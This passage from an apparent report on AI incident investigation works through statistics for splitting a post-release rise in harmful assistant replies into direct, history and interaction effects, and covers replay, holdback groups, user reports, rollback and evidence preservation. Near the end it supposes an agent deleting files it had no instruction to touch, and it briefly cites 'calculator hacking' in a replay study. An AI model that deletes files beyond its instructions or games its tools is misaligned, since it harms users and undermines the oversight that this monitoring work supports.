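The holdback rate rose from 100 to 110 without a change of model, so something else caused the increase, perhaps a seasonal surge in questions about leases. Replay changes only the model that writes the next reply, so the difference between 110 and 130 is the direct effect. The rates of 130 and 160 both come from the new model but with different conversation histories, so the remaining 30 harmful turns arise through the histories that the new model and its users create together. For example, users may trust the new model more and leave its errors uncorrected.

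In the notation used earlier, where 1 is the new model, 0 is the old one and H is the history that each produces, the total effect is

E[Y(1, H(1))] − E[Y(0, H(0))] = (160 − 130) + (130 − 110) = 50.

The table adds the approximate sampling error, which depends on how many replies the company labels for each rate.

| Part of the rise | Calculation | Estimate per 100,000 | 95% interval, 100,000 replies per rate | 95% interval, 1 million replies per rate |
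|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside change | 110 − 100 | 10 | −18 to 38 | 1 to 19 |
| Direct effect | 130 − 110 | 20 | −10 to 50 | 10 to 30 |
| Altered histories | 160 − 130 | 30 | −3 to 63 | 19 to 41 |
| Total effect of the release | 160 − 110 | 50 | 18 to 82 | 40 to 60 |

With 100,000 replies per rate, the company can tell that the release increased harm but not how. A million would be enough to separate the parts of the increase, but people can't read that many. A judge model would have to label most of them, and people would label a random sample to correct its errors. The intervals are calculated as if replies were independent. Clusters of faults within conversations would widen them, although the interval for the direct effect could be narrower because both models answer the same prefixes.

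The company can decide whether to keep the release from the total effect alone. At 10 million replies a day, a total effect of 50 per 100,000 means 5,000 extra harmful replies a day. Unless the new model's benefits outweigh this harm, the company should withdraw it and use the split to plan the repair.

### Where the model and the history interact

The 30 harmful turns that arise through altered histories may partly reflect how badly the new model handles those histories. To find out, the company can replay the old model on the new model's prefixes. It can also test both models on holdback prefixes after correcting any earlier faults, including user messages that repeat them. Suppose it finds these rates per 100,000 replies:

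| | Holdback histories with faults corrected | Holdback histories | New model's histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model replies | 80 | 110 | 125 |
| New model replies | 90 | 130 | 160 |

The new histories raise the old model's rate from 110 to 125, so 15 of the 30 harmful turns would occur whichever model replied. The other 15 occur only when the new model replies in the new histories:

160 − 125 − 130 + 110 = 15.

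Statisticians call this part mediated interaction, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the general formula. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* examines whether smoking causes strokes partly by widening small veins. In this example, mediated interaction would mean that wider veins led to strokes only in people who smoked.

The direct effect of 20 also has two parts. With corrected histories, the new model produces 10 more harmful turns than the old one, so its answers are worse even without earlier faults. The other 10 arise because it responds worse than the old model to the faults already in holdback conversations.

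Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that mediated interaction, which analysts often treat as a nuisance, can provide important clinical information. Here, the two interaction parts make up 25 of the 50 extra harmful turns, which suggests training the new model to recheck what it said earlier. If the old model's rate had risen to 140 in the new histories, the histories alone would explain all 30, and the company would do better to find out what made the histories worse.

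The split also depends on which change the analyst makes first. Changing the histories before the model would attribute 15 harmful turns to the histories and 35 to the model, instead of 30 and 20. Both splits add up to 50, so the company should say which order it used.

The grid also helps predict what will happen after a rollback. If the company puts the old model back into ongoing conversations, the rate will initially fall to about 125. It will approach 110 only as new conversations replace the old ones, and more slowly if the assistant's memory or users' habits carry over.

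Dividing up the losses people suffer is harder than dividing up harmful replies. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* lists the necessary assumptions, using exercise and Parkinson's disease as its example. One is that the treatment doesn't change anything else that affects both the intermediate variable and the outcome. The new model could break this assumption by making users more trusting. They would then correct fewer errors, which changes the history, and be more likely to act on a wrong answer.

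### What could change the result

A small replay error can change which part looks larger. To check for such an error, the company can replay the new model on its own prefixes, as Williams and colleagues did, and compare the result with the real rate of 160. Suppose the replay gives 152, which is 5% too low. If the replay on the holdback prefixes is also 5% too low, the corrected rate there is about 137 instead of 130. The direct effect then rises from 20 to 27, and the part due to altered histories falls from 30 to 23. The total effect is still 50 because it doesn't depend on replay.

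An error of 5% would be small by current standards, since OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For agents, Williams and colleagues note that a record of the original run is less useful for simulating tools when the new model takes very different actions. Replay may therefore be least reliable for comparing versions that behave very differently.

Users leaving can distort the total effect as well as the split. Suppose the new model's rate of 160 per 100,000 replies comes from 152 harmful replies out of 95,000, and some users have already left because of its mistakes. If they had stayed, they would have received another 5,000 replies, 23 of them harmful, and the rate would have been 175. The observed difference of 50 is therefore 15 lower than the model's effect across all the users assigned to it.

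Changes in use can also hide harm. Suppose each group has 10,000 users, who receive 10 replies each from the old model and 12 from the new one. The old model then produces 110 harmful replies and the new one 192, which is 82 more for the same number of users. The company should therefore report harm per assigned user as well as per reply.

Spillovers between the groups usually make the release look safer. If the new model's errors reach holdback users through shared documents, they may add 5 harmful turns to the holdback rate, raising it from 105 to 110. The true outside change would then be 5 instead of 10, and the true total effect 55 instead of 50. The stored holdback prefixes would contain some of the same errors, so the company couldn't tell from this replay how much of the extra 5 comes from the direct effect and how much from altered histories.

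### Why reports rose faster than harm

Users in the holdback group send 20 reports per 100,000 replies, and those with the new model send 40. Random review shows that harm rose by about 45% (from 110 to 160), but a company that relied on reports would conclude that the release had doubled it.

| | Holdback group | New model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful turns per 100,000 replies | 110 | 160 | 1.45 |
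| Reports per 100,000 replies | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| Reports per 100 harmful turns | 18 | 25 | 1.375 |

If the number of reports per harmful turn had stayed the same, the new model would have drawn about 29 reports. The rise in harm would therefore explain about 9 of the 20 additional reports, and the other 11 need another explanation. The new model's errors may be easier to notice or more serious. Its users may also be complaining about something harmless, such as its tone, or reporting the same problem several times.

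The company can investigate by matching each report to the reply it concerns. Suppose 15 of the 20 holdback reports concern harmful turns, compared with 22 of the 40 reports about the new model, and no reply has more than one report. In that case, users reported about 14% of harmful turns in both groups, so they were no more likely to report a harmful turn from the new model. But there were 18 complaints about new-model replies that reviewers consider sound, compared with 5 in the holdback group, and this difference accounts for 13 of the 20 additional reports. Reviewers should check those replies again before dismissing the complaints, because a user may know about a mistake that the transcript doesn't show.

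### What each method contributes

The question a company asks determines which data it can use and which assumptions it has to make, as *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) explains for medical models. The table applies this to the methods in the investigation.

| Method | What it identifies | Main assumption | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | How common harmful turns are in stored conversations | Every conversation has a known chance of review, and the labels are accurate | Missing conversations and harm that the transcript doesn't show |
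| User signals | Problems that users notice, sometimes with facts that reviewers lack | For comparisons over time, users notice and report the same share of problems | Harm that users don't recognise, or that affects someone else |
| History replacement | How particular earlier replies affect later ones | The user's recorded messages still make sense after the edit | What the user would have written instead |
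| Model replay | The direct effect of changing the model | The replay matches the real tools, instructions and filters | Users' reactions and later turns |
| Holdback group | The total effect of a release | The groups don't affect each other, and departures don't make them differ | Rare harms, and the route by which the harm arose |
| Sequential alarm | A rate that has probably passed a limit | The limit suits the unit the company counts, and the labels haven't changed | The cause, and harm that hasn't appeared yet |

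Counting harmful turns also reduces the delay in alarms based on later harm, a problem Feng and colleagues left for future work. A reviewer with the lease could mark the tenant's notice period as wrong the same day, weeks before the landlord's claim.

### Who can carry out the investigation

The developer of an assistant can do most of this work for its own product, but it may know little about products that other companies build on its model. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, developers don't know how people use their models unless those companies monitor the use and share the results. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and promises to business customers can also prevent sharing.

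Suppose a letting agency builds a helpline for tenants on an outside developer's model. The agency has the conversations and complaints, and it may hear about the lost rent. It can run its own holdback group only while the developer keeps the old model available. It can replay its stored prefixes through the developer's interface, but it usually can't see the model's full reasoning. The developer may also change a safety filter without telling the agency.

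| Task | Developer | Company using the model | Outside investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | Conversations in its own product that it has permission to read | Its own users' conversations, with the same limits | Only conversations that users or companies share |
| Holdback group | Yes, in its own product | Yes, while the old model remains available | No, unless a company cooperates |
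| Replay | Yes, with the model's reasoning and stored tool responses | Yes, usually without the full reasoning | Yes, with public conversations |
| User reports | Reports sent to the developer | Reports from its own customers | Public reports, news and social media |
| Rollback | Yes, for models it hosts | Yes, by changing the model or switching off a feature | No |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* compared the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. Six clearly described channels for reporting problems, but only Microsoft and NVIDIA clearly described ways to trace a model's outputs or behaviour in other companies' products. The comparison doesn't cover unpublished practices, so the other developers may do more than their policies suggest.

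An outside investigator relying on the public WildChat dataset couldn't reliably detect the direct effect in this example, because the new model's rate on holdback prefixes is only 1.2 times the old model's and estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4. WildChat is more useful for finding a fault that is new or much more common in one model. When Sheahan and Carroll used GPT-5.1 to replay WildChat conversations, calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to its rate in real use, even though the original conversations came from older models. In a sample of 100,000 replies, a fault that occurs in three of every 100,000 replies on average has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

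A company could let an outside investigator verify its calculation without releasing transcripts by publishing the rates of 100, 110, 130 and 160, along with the sample sizes, labelling rules and results of its replay check. The investigator would still need access to at least some conversations to verify the labels.

### Acting before the cause is known

An investigation like this one could take weeks, which is too long if people may suffer severe or irreversible harm. Suppose that, a day after a release, three users report that an agent deleted files it had no instruction to touch. The company thinks there is a 30% chance that the release is responsible. If it is, about 40 people a day will lose files. Leaving the new version running during a three-day investigation would cause an expected

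0.30 × 40 × 3 = 36

further losses. If going back to the old version would only delay some new features, the company should do so immediately, even though the release probably isn't the cause.

The old version isn't always the safest choice. If it has a known security weakness, the company could keep the new version and switch off the agent's ability to delete files. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can withdraw only the copies it hosts. One participant in workshops that Rao and colleagues describe called such models "impossible to retract". The developer would have to warn companies that run their own copies.

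A rollback can destroy evidence, so the company should start by saving whatever the change would erase or overwrite. Based partly on the monitoring guidelines in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, it should preserve:

- **The running system:** the exact model version, system prompt, filters, settings and tool permissions, with the time of each recent change.
- **The affected conversations:** inputs, replies, tool calls, tool responses and the contents of the assistant's memory. Tool responses are urgent because a web page or database may soon change.
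- **The records behind the rates:** which users were in the holdback group, each conversation's review probability, and the version of the judge that produced each label.
- **The effects on people:** who was affected, what happened to them and when.

If saving all this would take hours and the harm is severe, the company should stop the dangerous feature first and then copy what remains. Automatic logging makes the company less likely to face that choice. The guidelines recommend restricting who can read logs and storing them so that any unauthorised change can be detected. They also recommend collecting only the personal data needed to detect and document incidents, so the company should save the affected conversations instead of suspending deletion for every user. Removing names isn't enough protection, because attackers can sometimes still identify users.

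The law may also require developers to report an incident before they know its cause. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report certain critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Commission's draft template for serious incidents covers what went wrong and the likely cause, but leaves the definitive root cause for the final report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* proposes that reports mark details such as dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. In the lease investigation, the company could mark the number of harmful turns as estimated and the number of tenants who lost money as unknown.

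The proposed template also includes an end date, defined as the time when the system returned to normal. That could be weeks before the landlord claims the missing rent from the tenant, so the company should keep the case open and contact the people who received the wrong notice period while they still have time to correct it.
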